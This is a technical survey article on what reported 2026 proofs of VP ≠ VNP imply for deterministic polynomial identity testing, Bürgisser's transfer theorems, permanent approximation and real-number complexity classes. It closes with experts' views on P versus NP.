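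OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 now gives a larger lower bound than obstructions do for every n. If r multiplications suffice to approximate the n×n product, applying the scheme repeatedly to blocks shows that the exponent is at most log r/log n, so r is at least $n^{9/4}$. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch admits that a proof of optimality had never occurred to him.

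The case for continuing rests on what the November proofs do not provide. An obstruction would be an explicit certificate for particular values of n and m, while the November bounds give no information about any particular matrix size. For the 3×3 permanent, Landsberg, Manivel and Ressayre's bound and Grenet's construction leave 5, 6 and 7 as possible values of the border determinantal complexity. An obstruction for m = 5 or m = 6 would narrow that range.

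The November bounds also do not rule out writing the permanent as a determinant of quasi-polynomial size, either exactly or in the limit. Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova's theorem leaves open whether multiplicity obstructions can be used to prove an exponential bound. So far, though, these obstructions have apparently not yielded even a quadratic bound for the permanent, which the Hessian argument proves in a few lines. The search for them is now less speculative in one respect, because the November theorems show that the separation they would certify holds.

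Whether VP equals its closure has also become a more prominent question, because it no longer has to be settled to get from an exact lower bound to the programme's conjecture and is now a problem about approximation alone. The coefficients also have uses outside complexity theory. *Plethysm is in #BQP* connects them with the quantum marginal problem, the problem of determining which states of individual particles can belong to a common state of the whole system.

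## Do the proofs help to test polynomial identities without randomness?

Polynomial identity testing is the problem of deciding whether a given arithmetic circuit computes the zero polynomial. One can also check whether two circuits compute the same polynomial by testing their difference. A simple randomized algorithm solves the problem quickly, but nobody knows a deterministic algorithm that runs in polynomial time. In characteristic 0, the November theorems yield a deterministic test for circuits of polynomial degree that beats exhaustive search for very large circuits but is still far slower than the randomized algorithm.

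Multiplying out the polynomial is usually too slow. A circuit with 59 steps can compute (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₃₀ + y₃₀), which expands to 2³⁰ terms, or about a billion.

### The random test

The randomized algorithm puts random numbers into the circuit and looks at the result. If the result is not 0, the polynomial is certainly not zero. If the result is 0, the algorithm reports a zero polynomial and may be wrong. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma limits this error. Suppose a nonzero polynomial has degree d, and each variable gets a random value from a finite set S of field elements. Then the result is 0 with probability at most

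$$\frac{d}{|S|}.$$

In one variable this holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With more variables, the polynomial equals $x^i h$ plus terms with lower powers of x, where x is one of the variables and h is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − i in the others. By induction, h becomes 0 with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. Otherwise a polynomial of degree i in x remains, and a random x is a root with probability at most i/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

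For example, suppose we test whether the 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has the same permanent and determinant. The difference is 2bc. If we choose each entry at random from 0 to 9, the difference is 0 whenever b or c is 0, which is 19 of the 100 possible pairs. The lemma bounds the probability of this by 2/10. The probability that five independent tries all give 0 is 0.19⁵, or about 1 in 4,000. With a million possible values per entry, a single try gives 0 with probability at most 2 in a million.

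The field must have enough elements for this. Modulo 2, for instance, the nonzero polynomial x² − x equals 0 at both elements of the field. Kun, on the blog Math ∩ Programming, states the problem only for sufficiently large fields.

Researchers have found a way to test some special identities without randomness. A number n ≥ 2 is prime exactly when (x + 1)ⁿ and xⁿ + 1 have the same coefficients modulo n. For n = 5, the middle coefficients of (x + 1)ⁿ are 5, 10, 10 and 5, which are all 0 modulo 5. For n = 4, they are 4, 6 and 4, and the 6 is not 0 modulo 4. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena used an identity of this type to build the first deterministic polynomial-time test for primes.

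Exhaustive search can always test general circuits without randomness. If S has d + 1 elements, the error bound d/(d + 1) is below 1, so a nonzero polynomial is nonzero somewhere on the grid of all combinations of values from S. Checking the grid takes up to $(d+1)^N$ evaluations for N variables.

### From a hard polynomial to a test

In *Derandomizing Polynomial Identity Tests Means Proving Circuit Lower Bounds* (2004), Kabanets and Impagliazzo used a hard polynomial to shorten this search. They proved that if the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits, a deterministic algorithm can test whether an arithmetic formula is identically zero in subexponential time.

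The construction replaces the circuit's N variables with permanents of small matrices, whose entries are drawn from a much smaller set of new variables, called seeds. Any two permanents may share some seeds, but not many.

Polynomials modulo a prime give a simple way to choose the seeds. We arrange 20 seeds in a grid with five rows and four columns, numbered from 0. Each polynomial p(t) = α + βt + γt² modulo 5 selects the seed in row p(t) of each column t. There are 125 such polynomials, and two different ones agree for at most two values of t, so we get 125 sets of four seeds, and any two sets share at most two seeds. We can then replace each variable of a circuit in 125 variables with the 2×2 permanent of a different set. For a circuit of degree 2, this reduces exhaustive search from 3¹²⁵ ≈ 4·10⁵⁹ evaluations to 5²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴. The base rises from 3 to 5 because the substitution doubles the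 degree to 4.

Some nonzero polynomials always become 0 under such a substitution, since 125 polynomials in 20 variables satisfy some algebraic relation. The test is still correct if no nonzero polynomial that becomes 0 has a small circuit. A large permanent can guarantee this, but the 2×2 permanent is too easy to compute.

To see why, suppose that a small circuit computes a nonzero polynomial but gives 0 after the substitution. Replace its variables one at a time. At some step the polynomial changes from nonzero to 0. Call the variable replaced at this step z, and the permanent that replaces it f(y), where y stands for its seeds. Now give constant values to all other seeds and all variables not yet replaced, chosen so that the polynomial before this step stays nonzero. The result is a nonzero polynomial g(y, z) with

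$$g(y,f(y))=0.$$

This g still has a small circuit, because we can write out every term of the permanents inserted earlier. Each of them shares only a few seeds with y, and its other seeds are now constants. No term of a permanent contains the square of a variable, so a permanent that shares r seeds with y has at most $2^r$ terms.

Since f(y) is a root of g, z − f(y) divides g. Erich Kaltofen proved in the 1980s that in characteristic 0 every factor of a low-degree polynomial with a small circuit also has a small circuit. Setting z to 0 and changing the sign then gives a small circuit for f, which is impossible if the permanent is hard enough. The argument needs factorization because a circuit for g need not compute f along the way. For instance, a circuit for g = z² − f² may compute f² without ever computing f.

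### What the November bound gives

For circuits whose size, degree and number of variables are all at most n, the test replaces the variables with k×k permanents, where k is at most n. The seeds form a grid with k² columns and a prime number of rows between k² and 2k², and polynomials of degree below log n determine the sets. This yields more than n sets. Any two share fewer than log n seeds, so each permanent written out in the argument above has fewer than n terms. If the test gave a wrong result for one of these circuits, the k×k permanent would therefore have a circuit of size at most $n^a$, where a is a constant.

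Anthropic's theorem rules this out when $2^{c(\log k)^{4/3}}$ is larger than $n^a$, which means

$$\log k\ >\ \Big(\frac{a}{c}\,\log n\Big)^{3/4}.$$

So k can be as small as $2^{O((\log n)^{3/4})}$, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. There are at most 2k⁴ seeds, and the degree after the substitution is at most nk ≤ n². Exhaustive search over the seeds takes at most

$$(n^2+1)^{2k^4}=2^{2^{O((\log n)^{3/4})}}$$

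evaluations. This is $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, where o(1) stands for an exponent that tends to 0. Computing the permanents with Ryser's formula does not change the form of this bound.

The constant c is unknown, but the algorithm can use $k=2^{(\log n)^{4/5}}$, rounded up, which is large enough for any c once n is sufficiently large. The running time is still $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, but no one knows how large n must be for the algorithm to be correct.

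Other lower bounds for the permanent lead to other running times:

| Lower bound for the k×k permanent | Sufficient k | Time of the deterministic test |
|---|---|---|
| larger than every polynomial | $n^{\varepsilon}$, for any fixed ε > 0 | $2^{n^{\delta}}$, for any fixed δ > 0 |
| $2^{c(\log k)^{5/4}}$ (OpenAI) | $2^{O((\log n)^{4/5})}$ | $2^{2^{O((\log n)^{4/5})}}$ |
| $2^{c(\log k)^{4/3}}$ (Anthropic) | $2^{O((\log n)^{3/4})}$ | $2^{2^{O((\log n)^{3/4})}}$ |
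| $2^{ck}$ (unproved) | $O(\log n)$ | $2^{O((\log n)^5)}$ |

Any superpolynomial lower bound that holds for all large k therefore gives a subexponential-time test, and a larger bound gives a faster one.

Aaronson does not draw this consequence from the proofs, nor does Fortnow on Computational Complexity, and apparently nobody had published it by early December 2026. Fortnow mentions identity testing only as a problem that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time.

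The test has no practical use. If the constant hidden in $k=2^{O((\log n)^{3/4})}$ were 1, k would be 256 for a circuit with n = 65,536 variables. There would be up to 8.6 billion seeds, so the substitution would make the search much longer. It would reduce the number of variables only above about n = 2²⁶⁰.

An exponential lower bound for the permanent would give a quasi-polynomial-time test, since on the order of (log n)⁴ seed variables would be enough. The test would still not run in polynomial time, because trying just two values for each variable takes $2^{(\log n)^4}$ evaluations.

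The November bounds also fall too far short of exponential to establish the algebraic natural proofs barrier for VNP. The proof of that barrier needs permanents of size polynomial in log N to produce a list of N coefficients on which a given small circuit is not 0. An exponential lower bound would allow permanents this small, but Anthropic's bound requires their size k to be about $2^{(\log N)^{3/4}}$, which is far too large.

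### The conditions on field, degree and size

The derivation works over fields of characteristic 0. In odd characteristic p the permanent is hard as well, but the factorization step can fail. In characteristic 3, for example,

$$(z-f)^3=z^3-f^3,$$

so a small circuit for the left side may reveal a small circuit for f³ only, and there is apparently no general way to turn this into one for f. In characteristic 2, one could use the Hamilton cycle polynomial instead of the permanent, but the problem with p-th powers remains.

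The degree must be polynomial because both the factorization theorem and the size of the grid depend on it. The degree of a general circuit can exceed any polynomial in its size, but a formula of size s has degree at most s, which is why Kabanets and Impagliazzo's theorem refers to formulas. Polynomial-size branching programs also have polynomial degree. Over the integers, constants must count toward the degree too, because repeated squaring can turn 2 into a number with exponentially many digits.

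VP ≠ VNP alone would give a weaker test, because there could be long gaps between the values of k for which the permanent is hard. In such a gap, the nearest hard permanent may be much too small or much too large for the circuit being tested. Both November bounds hold for all large k, so the test works for all large n.

### What a fast test would imply

Kabanets and Impagliazzo also proved a converse. If a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can test whether an arithmetic circuit over the integers computes the zero polynomial, then NEXP contains problems without polynomial-size Boolean circuits, or the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits.

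The proof assumes that there is a fast test and that both conclusions are false. If every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size Boolean circuits, earlier theorems imply that one can solve all these problems in polynomial time with the help of a subroutine for permanents. If the permanent also has small arithmetic circuits, a nondeterministic program can guess circuits $C_1,C_2,\dots,C_k$ for permanents of size 1 to k. It then uses the identity test to check that $C_1(x)=x$ and that each circuit expands correctly along the first row in terms of the one before it. For size 2 the identity is

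$$C_2(a,b,c,d)=a\,C_1(d)+b\,C_1(c).$$

If all k identities hold, the guessed circuits are correct. The program could therefore solve every problem in NEXP by guessing and checking in polynomial time, which contradicts a diagonalization theorem. If the program used the randomized test instead, it would need random bits, and the contradiction would disappear.

Before November, a fast deterministic test would have proved a major lower bound, either that NEXP lacks small Boolean circuits or that the permanent lacks small arithmetic circuits. The bound for the permanent is now a theorem, so this either-or conclusion is true whether or not a fast test exists. A fast test would therefore no longer imply anything new by this argument, and in particular we could not use the argument to conclude that NEXP lacks small Boolean circuits.

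The proof can still give new information if we allow larger circuits for the permanent. If the permanent had circuits of quasi-polynomial size, a polynomial-time identity test would let us guess and check them in quasi-polynomial time, which is still far too little to solve every problem in NEXP. A polynomial-time test would therefore imply that NEXP lacks polynomial-size Boolean circuits or that the permanent lacks quasi-polynomial-size arithmetic circuits with integer constants. The November theorems do not settle either lower bound.

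The test derived from Anthropic's bound is too slow for this argument. If the k×k permanent had circuits of size $2^{(\log k)^t}$, checking them with that test would take time

$$2^{2^{O((\log k)^{3t/4})}}.$$

This is safely below exponential time only if t is less than 4/3, and Anthropic's theorem already excludes circuits of that size. Using the lower bound to build a test, and then using that test to derive a lower bound, therefore proves nothing new.

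A more recent either-or theorem, from Chatterjee and Tengse's *Lower Bounds from Succinct Hitting Sets*, is in the same position. It concerns sets of test points that are themselves coefficient lists of polynomials with small circuits. If such points suffice to test all circuits in VP, then VP ≠ VNP, or a strong lower bound holds for TC⁰, a class of Boolean circuits of constant depth. The theorem assumes the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Anthropic proved shortly before VP ≠ VNP, so it now holds unconditionally. But because VP ≠ VNP is true, the theorem can no longer lead to a bound for TC⁰.

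### Deterministic tests in 2025 and 2026

Subexponential tests for constant-depth circuits existed before the November theorems. They were hard to obtain because factoring a polynomial computed by a shallow circuit might produce a deep circuit, and then a lower bound for shallow circuits would not help. In 2018 Chi-Ning Chou, Mrinal Kumar and Noam Solomon showed that the construction still works for constant depth if the hard polynomial has low degree. Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas's 2021 lower bound provided such a polynomial. In characteristic 0, this gives a test for polynomial-size circuits of any constant depth that takes time about $n^{n^\varepsilon}$, for every fixed ε > 0. Forbes has extended the lower bound to every field, but this does not automatically extend the test, because p-th powers cause the same problem in small characteristic.

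In 2025 Somnath Bhattacharjee, Kumar and colleagues proved that, in characteristic 0, factors of polynomials with small constant-depth circuits also have small constant-depth circuits, so the restriction to low degree is no longer needed.

The November test also covers these shallow circuits, and for large n it should be faster at most depths. With the generator described above and the older lower bound for depth four, k would have to be about $2^{(\log n)^{0.87}}$, up to powers of log log n in the exponent. With Anthropic's bound, the 0.87 becomes 0.75.

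Robert Andrews and Michael Forbes found another generator for shallow circuits in 2022. It arranges the variables in a matrix and replaces this matrix with a low-rank product of two thin matrices. A nonzero polynomial that vanishes on all matrices of low rank is at least about as hard to compute as a smaller determinant, and constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute large determinants.

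Polynomial-time tests exist only for much more restricted circuits. In 2025 Abhibhav Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Akash Sengupta gave the first polynomial-time test for sums of three products whose factors have constant degree. The general constant-depth tests are much slower, but they work for any number of products.

Some generators need no hard polynomial at all. Hu, van Melkebeek and Morgan (2024), in *Polynomial Identity Testing via Evaluation of Rational Functions*, assign a fixed number to every variable and replace the variable with the value of a rational function of low degree at that number. The coefficients of the function are the seeds. In the simplest case the function is at + b. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, they become a + b, 2a + b and 3a + b. The test then misses

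$$x_1-2x_2+x_3,$$

which is 0 for all a and b. Functions of higher degree detect this polynomial but miss more complicated ones, so the generator is useful for classes of circuits that cannot compute any of the polynomials it misses.

The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a result on black-box identity testing for noncommutative polynomials. Such tests evaluate a circuit without using its internal structure. The result covers different characteristics uniformly.

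There is another possible route to nearly polynomial time for ordinary, commutative circuits. In 2019 Kumar, Ramprasad Saptharishi and Anamay Tengse studied circuits of size and degree at most s in a fixed number N of variables, where exhaustive search takes $(s+1)^N$ evaluations. They proved that if, for some large enough fixed N and all s > N, an explicit list of $(s+1)^{N-\varepsilon}$ points is enough to test these circuits, then all circuits of polynomial degree can be tested in slightly more than polynomial time. The November bounds do not provide this saving, because when N is fixed and s grows, the generator soon uses more seeds than there are variables.

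The November bounds also give a deterministic algorithm that finds all the factors of a polynomial over the rational numbers in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, if the polynomial is given by a circuit of polynomial degree. This follows from the test derived above, because Swastik Kopparty, Shubhangi Saraf and Amir Shpilka showed in 2014 that identity testing is the only step in factoring such polynomials for which fast algorithms need randomness. For a long time, no fast deterministic algorithm was known for factoring over prime fields, even for polynomials in one variable. The OpenAI collection lists deterministic factorization over these fields among its results.

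## What do the proofs say about P versus NP and about other models of computation?

The November theorems do not prove that P and NP differ. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. The theorems do not even prove that an ordinary computer needs more than polynomial time to compute the permanent of a 0-1 matrix, although there is strong reason to expect that it does. Valiant showed in 1979 that computing this permanent is complete for #P, the class of functions that count the solutions of an NP problem. Seinosuke Toda later showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for the permanent would give one for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which contains NP.

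### Formal polynomials and their values

An arithmetic circuit must produce the permanent as a formal polynomial, while a program only has to find the right value for each input. Over finite fields, finding the values can be much easier than producing the polynomial. In the field with three elements, x³ − x is 0 for every x, so the permanent of the n × n matrix with entries $x_{i,j}^3-x_{i,j}$ is always 0, and a program can print 0 without reading the matrix. But by the November theorems, arithmetic circuits for this polynomial have superpolynomial size. Its terms of lowest degree form the ordinary permanent, up to sign, and isolating them enlarges a circuit by a factor of only about n², so a small circuit for this polynomial would give a small circuit for the permanent.

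Over the integers, a computer can use the digits of a number, which an arithmetic circuit cannot read. Bürgisser points out that the permanent is the coefficient of $y_1y_2\cdots y_n$ in

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_{i,1}y_1+\dots+a_{i,n}y_n\big).$$

The November bounds depend on the restriction to additions and multiplications. Arithmetic circuits that could also read a digit in base B would compute the permanent of an n×n matrix of non-negative integers in polynomially many steps, if B is large enough. For example, for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 100. Then (y₁ + 2y₂)(3y₁ + 4y₂) = 201·403 = 81,003, or 8|10|03 in blocks of two digits, and the middle block is the permanent, 1·4 + 2·3 = 10. For an n×n matrix, the same method works with $y_j=B^{(n+1)^{j-1}}$, and repeated squaring produces these powers in polynomially many steps. The method is impractical on a real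 computer because the numbers have exponentially many digits.

Some digits of the permanent are easy to compute. Plus and minus are the same modulo 2, so the permanent and the determinant of an integer matrix are either both even or both odd, like 450 and 0 in the earlier example. Valiant showed that any fixed number of the permanent's final binary digits is also easy to compute.

The theorems also do not rule out a small arithmetic circuit that gives the permanent of every 0-1 matrix but computes a different polynomial. On inputs of 0 and 1, xy acts as AND and 1 − x as NOT, so arithmetic circuits can simulate Boolean ones. Such circuits would therefore exist if #P functions had polynomial-size Boolean circuits, so ruling them out would also prove a lower bound for Boolean circuits.

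### The Boolean analogue

On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the Boolean analogue of VP ≠ VNP as the statement that polynomial-size AND-OR-NOT circuits of depth O((log n)²) cannot compute all #P functions. This statement is different from P ≠ NP, despite the similar names. It restricts the depth because VP circuits need only depth O((log n)²).

This is weaker than the statement that NP lacks polynomial-size circuits, which would imply P ≠ NP. A circuit that counts solutions also determines whether any exist, so if NP lacks polynomial-size circuits, then #P lacks them at every depth. The converse is not known to hold. Fortnow would still regard the weaker statement as a major separation of complexity classes.

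Even this statement does not follow from the November theorems, because arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. Fortnow supports this by noting that deciding whether a Boolean circuit of depth two ever outputs true is NP-complete, while the randomized identity test quickly decides whether a VP circuit computes a nonzero polynomial. For example, the formula "x₁ and x₂ and … and x₃₀" is true for only one of about a billion settings, so random guessing almost never finds that setting, but the polynomial x₁x₂⋯x₃₀ is nonzero at almost every point over a large field.

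In characteristic 2, Anthropic's theorem appears to offer a shortcut to a Boolean result, that P/poly and ⊕P/poly differ. P/poly is the class of problems that have polynomial-size Boolean circuits, and ⊕P/poly concerns whether the number of solutions is odd or even. Over the field with two elements, Bürgisser identifies P/poly with polynomial-size arithmetic circuits that have no limit on degree, and ⊕P/poly with the corresponding version of VNP. Guillaume Malod proved that these two arithmetic classes differ exactly when VP and VNP differ, and Anthropic's theorem covers characteristic 2.

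But Malod's theorem is about formal polynomials, while the identification with Boolean classes is about functions. In this field, x² and x are different polynomials with the same values, so every Boolean function corresponds to many polynomials, and one of them may be hard to compute while another is easy.

Bürgisser gives a more natural example of the same problem. Put a variable $x_{i,j}$ on every pair of n points. Over the field with three elements, consider the sum, over all ways to split the points into two nonempty groups, of the product of $x_{i,j}^2$ for all pairs that the split separates. For n = 3 this is

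$$x_{1,2}^2x_{1,3}^2+x_{1,2}^2x_{2,3}^2+x_{1,3}^2x_{2,3}^2 .$$

The square of a nonzero element is 1 in this field, so a product is 1 if all the separated pairs have nonzero values and 0 otherwise. For a product to be 1, points joined by a pair with value 0 must stay together. If these pairs connect the points into c clusters, the sum is $2^{c-1}-1$ modulo 3, which a Boolean circuit can easily compute. Yet Bürgisser proved that the polynomial is outside VP if polynomial-size Boolean circuits cannot count the solutions of all NP problems modulo 3.

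### Bürgisser's transfer theorem

In the other direction, Bürgisser proved in 2000 that if VP and VNP were equal over a field of characteristic 0, every #P function, and therefore every problem in NP, would have polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The theorem assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic proved in November 2026.

Suppose the permanent had polynomial-size circuits over the complex numbers. A Boolean circuit meant to simulate them on 0-1 matrices cannot store arbitrary complex constants, so Bürgisser treats the constants as unknowns. Requiring the circuit to compute the permanent then gives a system of polynomial equations with integer coefficients, which the original constants solve. He next finds a prime p modulo which the system also has a solution.

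For example, the circuit (x + √2)(x − √2) computes x² − 2. Modulo 7, the number 3 can replace √2 because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2, so (x + 3)(x − 3) also equals x² − 2. Modulo 5, no number can replace √2. The generalized Riemann hypothesis implies that suitable primes with polynomially many digits exist. A Boolean circuit can store the replaced constants and calculate modulo such a prime. The permanent of an n × n matrix of 0s and 1s is at most n!, so if the prime is larger than n!, the remainder equals the permanent.

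*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) considers the constant-free version of VP versus VNP, in which circuits may use only the constants −1, 0 and 1. These constants exist modulo every prime, so no hypothesis is necessary. If the two constant-free classes were equal, polynomial-size Boolean circuits could solve every problem in NP and in PP, the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all candidate solutions are correct. The paper also shows that separating VP from VNP over any single field separates the constant-free classes, so the November theorems settle this version too.

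Bürgisser concludes from the transfer theorem that anyone who wants to prove that NP lacks polynomial-size circuits must first prove VP ≠ VNP. That step is now complete, but the theorem does not help with the next one. It shows that NP would have polynomial-size circuits if VP equaled VNP, and it implies nothing about NP now that the two classes are known to differ.

If the permanent had quasi-polynomial-size arithmetic circuits, which the November bounds do not rule out, eliminating constants in the same way would give quasi-polynomial-size Boolean circuits for all #P functions. A proof that some #P function needs Boolean circuits of more than quasi-polynomial size would therefore also improve the lower bound for the permanent in characteristic 0.

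### Approximating the permanent

Computing the permanent of a 0-1 matrix exactly is #P-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP. The November theorems don't rule out such an algorithm, or a moderately fast exponential one. A fast algorithm for approximating these permanents already exists.

In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomized algorithm that approximates the permanent of any n × n matrix with non-negative entries. For every ε > 0, its answer is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the permanent with high probability, and its running time is polynomial in n and 1/ε. Later work reduced the dependence on n to n⁷, up to logarithmic factors.

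The algorithm replaces counting with random sampling. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) has permanent 1. If we replace the 0 with a number λ, the permanent becomes 1 + λ. At λ = 1, the permanent is 2, and the two ways to assign workers to jobs have equal weight. If we lower λ to 1/2, one assignment keeps its weight and the other loses half, so the average factor is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4, and the permanent falls to 2·3/4 = 1.5. For a large matrix, the algorithm estimates this average factor from random assignments. It starts with a matrix of 1s, whose permanent is n!, and lowers the entries that should be 0 in many small steps until their effect on the permanent is negligible. Multiplying n! by the estimated factors gives an estimate of the original matrix's permanent.

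Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda draw random assignments with a random walk between complete assignments and assignments that leave one worker and one job free. Each step changes a pair or two. The incomplete assignments may vastly outnumber the complete ones, so the walk could almost never reach a complete one. To prevent this, the algorithm gives a weight to each of the n² combinations of a free worker and a free job. With the right weights, each combination is about as likely as all the complete assignments together, so the walk spends about one step in n² + 1 at a complete assignment. The algorithm estimates these weights as it lowers the entries.

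Non-negative entries are essential for approximation. An algorithm that could approximate the permanent within a factor of 2, even for matrices with negative entries, would also determine the permanent's sign. By Valiant's completeness theorem, per(A) − t is the permanent of a matrix of polynomial size for any number t. Binary search on t, using the sign of per(A) − t at each step, would then find the exact permanent of a 0-1 matrix A.

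The November bounds for approximating circuits do not conflict with Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda's algorithm, because it uses random bits and comparisons and never constructs a polynomial.

### Computing with real numbers

In 1989 Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale introduced a model for computations with exact real numbers. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare two real numbers in a single step, however many digits they have. The length of an input is the number of real numbers in it. The model has its own complexity classes:

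- $P_{\mathbb R}$ contains the yes-or-no problems that these machines solve in polynomially many steps.
- $NP_{\mathbb R}$ contains the problems whose yes-instances have a certificate of polynomially many real numbers that a machine can check in polynomially many steps. A complete problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a real solution.
- $\Sigma_2^{\mathbb R}$ allows two rounds of real numbers. The answer is yes if there is a first list that passes the check together with every possible second list.
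- $PAR_{\mathbb R}$ contains the problems that machines solve in polynomial time with many processors working in parallel. Formally, they have circuits of polynomial depth but possibly exponential size.

Each class in this list is contained in the next. If we replace the real numbers with the field of two elements, the first two classes become P and NP, and the last becomes PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

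Whether P equals NP in a model of computation depends on which operations the machines may use. *A negative answer to the final question in "Les petits cailloux"* (2026) mentions that the corresponding classes P and NP are equal for some infinite number systems or similar structures.

Bürgisser proved in 2004 that if the permanent has no polynomial-size approximating circuits over the complex numbers, then $P_{\mathbb R}\ne PAR_{\mathbb R}$. Both November papers prove this premise, so the separation now follows.

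The connection appears in the problem of deciding whether y = per(A) for a given number y and n × n matrix A. This problem is in $PAR_{\mathbb R}$ because parallel processors can compute all 2ⁿ terms of Ryser's formula at once. Suppose a machine could solve it in polynomially many steps. Its answer must change from no to yes exactly on the surface y = per(A), so one of its comparisons must involve a polynomial g that is 0 on a piece of this surface. Since y − per(A) does not factor, it must divide g.

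The polynomial g has a small circuit but can have exponential degree, because the machine can square numbers repeatedly. Kaltofen's factorization theorem does not apply to such polynomials, but Bürgisser showed that their low-degree factors have small approximating circuits. The permanent would then have small approximating circuits too, which the November bounds rule out. A lower bound for exact circuits alone would not have been enough for this argument.

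In November 2026, the GitHub user samueleverett01 derived the stronger results $NP_{\mathbb R}\ne PAR_{\mathbb R}$ and $\Sigma_2^{\mathbb R}\ne PAR_{\mathbb R}$ from the permanent in *bss-permanent-separations*. The work is mostly AI-written and formalized in Lean. It also separates $PAR_{\mathbb R}$ from $BIP_{\mathbb R}$, which is probably the class of problems with interactive proofs in which the two parties exchange bits.

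A certificate complicates the argument above, since the machine's comparisons then also involve the numbers in the certificate and may define the permanent only implicitly. Newton's method might get around this. For instance, a certificate z > 0 with z² = 1 + a defines the square root of 1 + a. Starting from z = 1, Newton's method gives 1 + a/2 after one step, and each further step roughly doubles the number of correct terms of the power series. The permanent has degree n, so about log n steps would recover it if the equations are well behaved near the starting point.

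None of these results separates $P_{\mathbb R}$ from $NP_{\mathbb R}$. The counterpart of $NP_{\mathbb R}\ne PAR_{\mathbb R}$ over the field with two elements is NP ≠ PSPACE, which is also open. The proof does not carry over because it uses polynomials that vanish on a continuous surface, and strings of bits do not form such a surface.

### Obstacles that have disappeared

The November theorems remove some obstacles to separating P from NP in such models. A machine that can only add, subtract and test for equality needs exponentially many steps to decide whether some nonempty subset of n complex numbers adds up to 0. For typical inputs every test fails, and each test can exclude only one of the 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets.

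A machine that can also multiply might exclude all subsets with one test. For n = 2 it can check whether x₁x₂(x₁ + x₂) is 0, and in general it needs the product of all 2ⁿ − 1 sums. *Interpolation in Valiant's theory* (2007) proves that if the constant-free versions of VP and VNP were equal, such exponential products would have small circuits. This problem and many similar ones could then not have been used to separate P from NP over the complex numbers. Now that the classes are known to differ, using them this way is possible again, although the product may still have small circuits for some other reason.

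A second prerequisite for separating P from NP over the complex or real numbers is that some polynomials in VPSPACE are hard to evaluate. VPSPACE consists, roughly, of the polynomials whose coefficients a computer can find with a polynomial amount of memory. *VPSPACE and a transfer theorem over the complex field* (Koiran and Perifel, 2007) proves that if all of these polynomials were easy to evaluate, P would equal PAR, and therefore NP, over the complex numbers. *VPSPACE and a Transfer Theorem over the Reals*, also by Koiran and Perifel, proves the same for the real numbers. The permanent is hard, and it belongs to VPSPACE because each of its coefficients is 0 or 1.

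Shub and Smale proved that P ≠ NP over the complex numbers if every sequence of nonzero multiples of n! is hard to compute from −1, 0 and 1. Hard here means that no polynomial in log n bounds the number of additions and multiplications needed. Bürgisser later showed that if n! itself is hard in this sense, the constant-free versions of VP and VNP differ. They do differ, but we cannot infer from this whether n! is hard. If n! were easy to compute, polynomial-size Boolean circuits could factor integers.

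### Expert judgements on P versus NP

On November 4, before the two proofs appeared, Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still believed P versus NP needed new techniques that AI would not find on its own. The proofs did not change his view much. He calls VP ≠ VNP the most important complexity result of the year so far, but sees no technique in it that can "handle the full power of computation", and he still considers P versus NP far out of reach for both people and machines.

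Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. When the physicist Daniel Harlow asked whether the new proofs raised it again, Aaronson said it was back up to 96%. Bürgisser's theorem gives a reason for an increase, because VP = VNP was one way NP could have had small circuits. The increase is small, presumably because few experts thought VP = VNP was likely.

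张 reports two more opinions from *New Scientist*. Gur considers the results a powerful tool for studying how hard computational problems are, but says the tool's scope needs more research. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP still requires new mathematical methods.

Aaronson differs from Fortnow mainly on what AI might do next. He takes seriously the possibility that a proof of P ≠ NP will follow soon, but does not guess whether it would take a day or a year.
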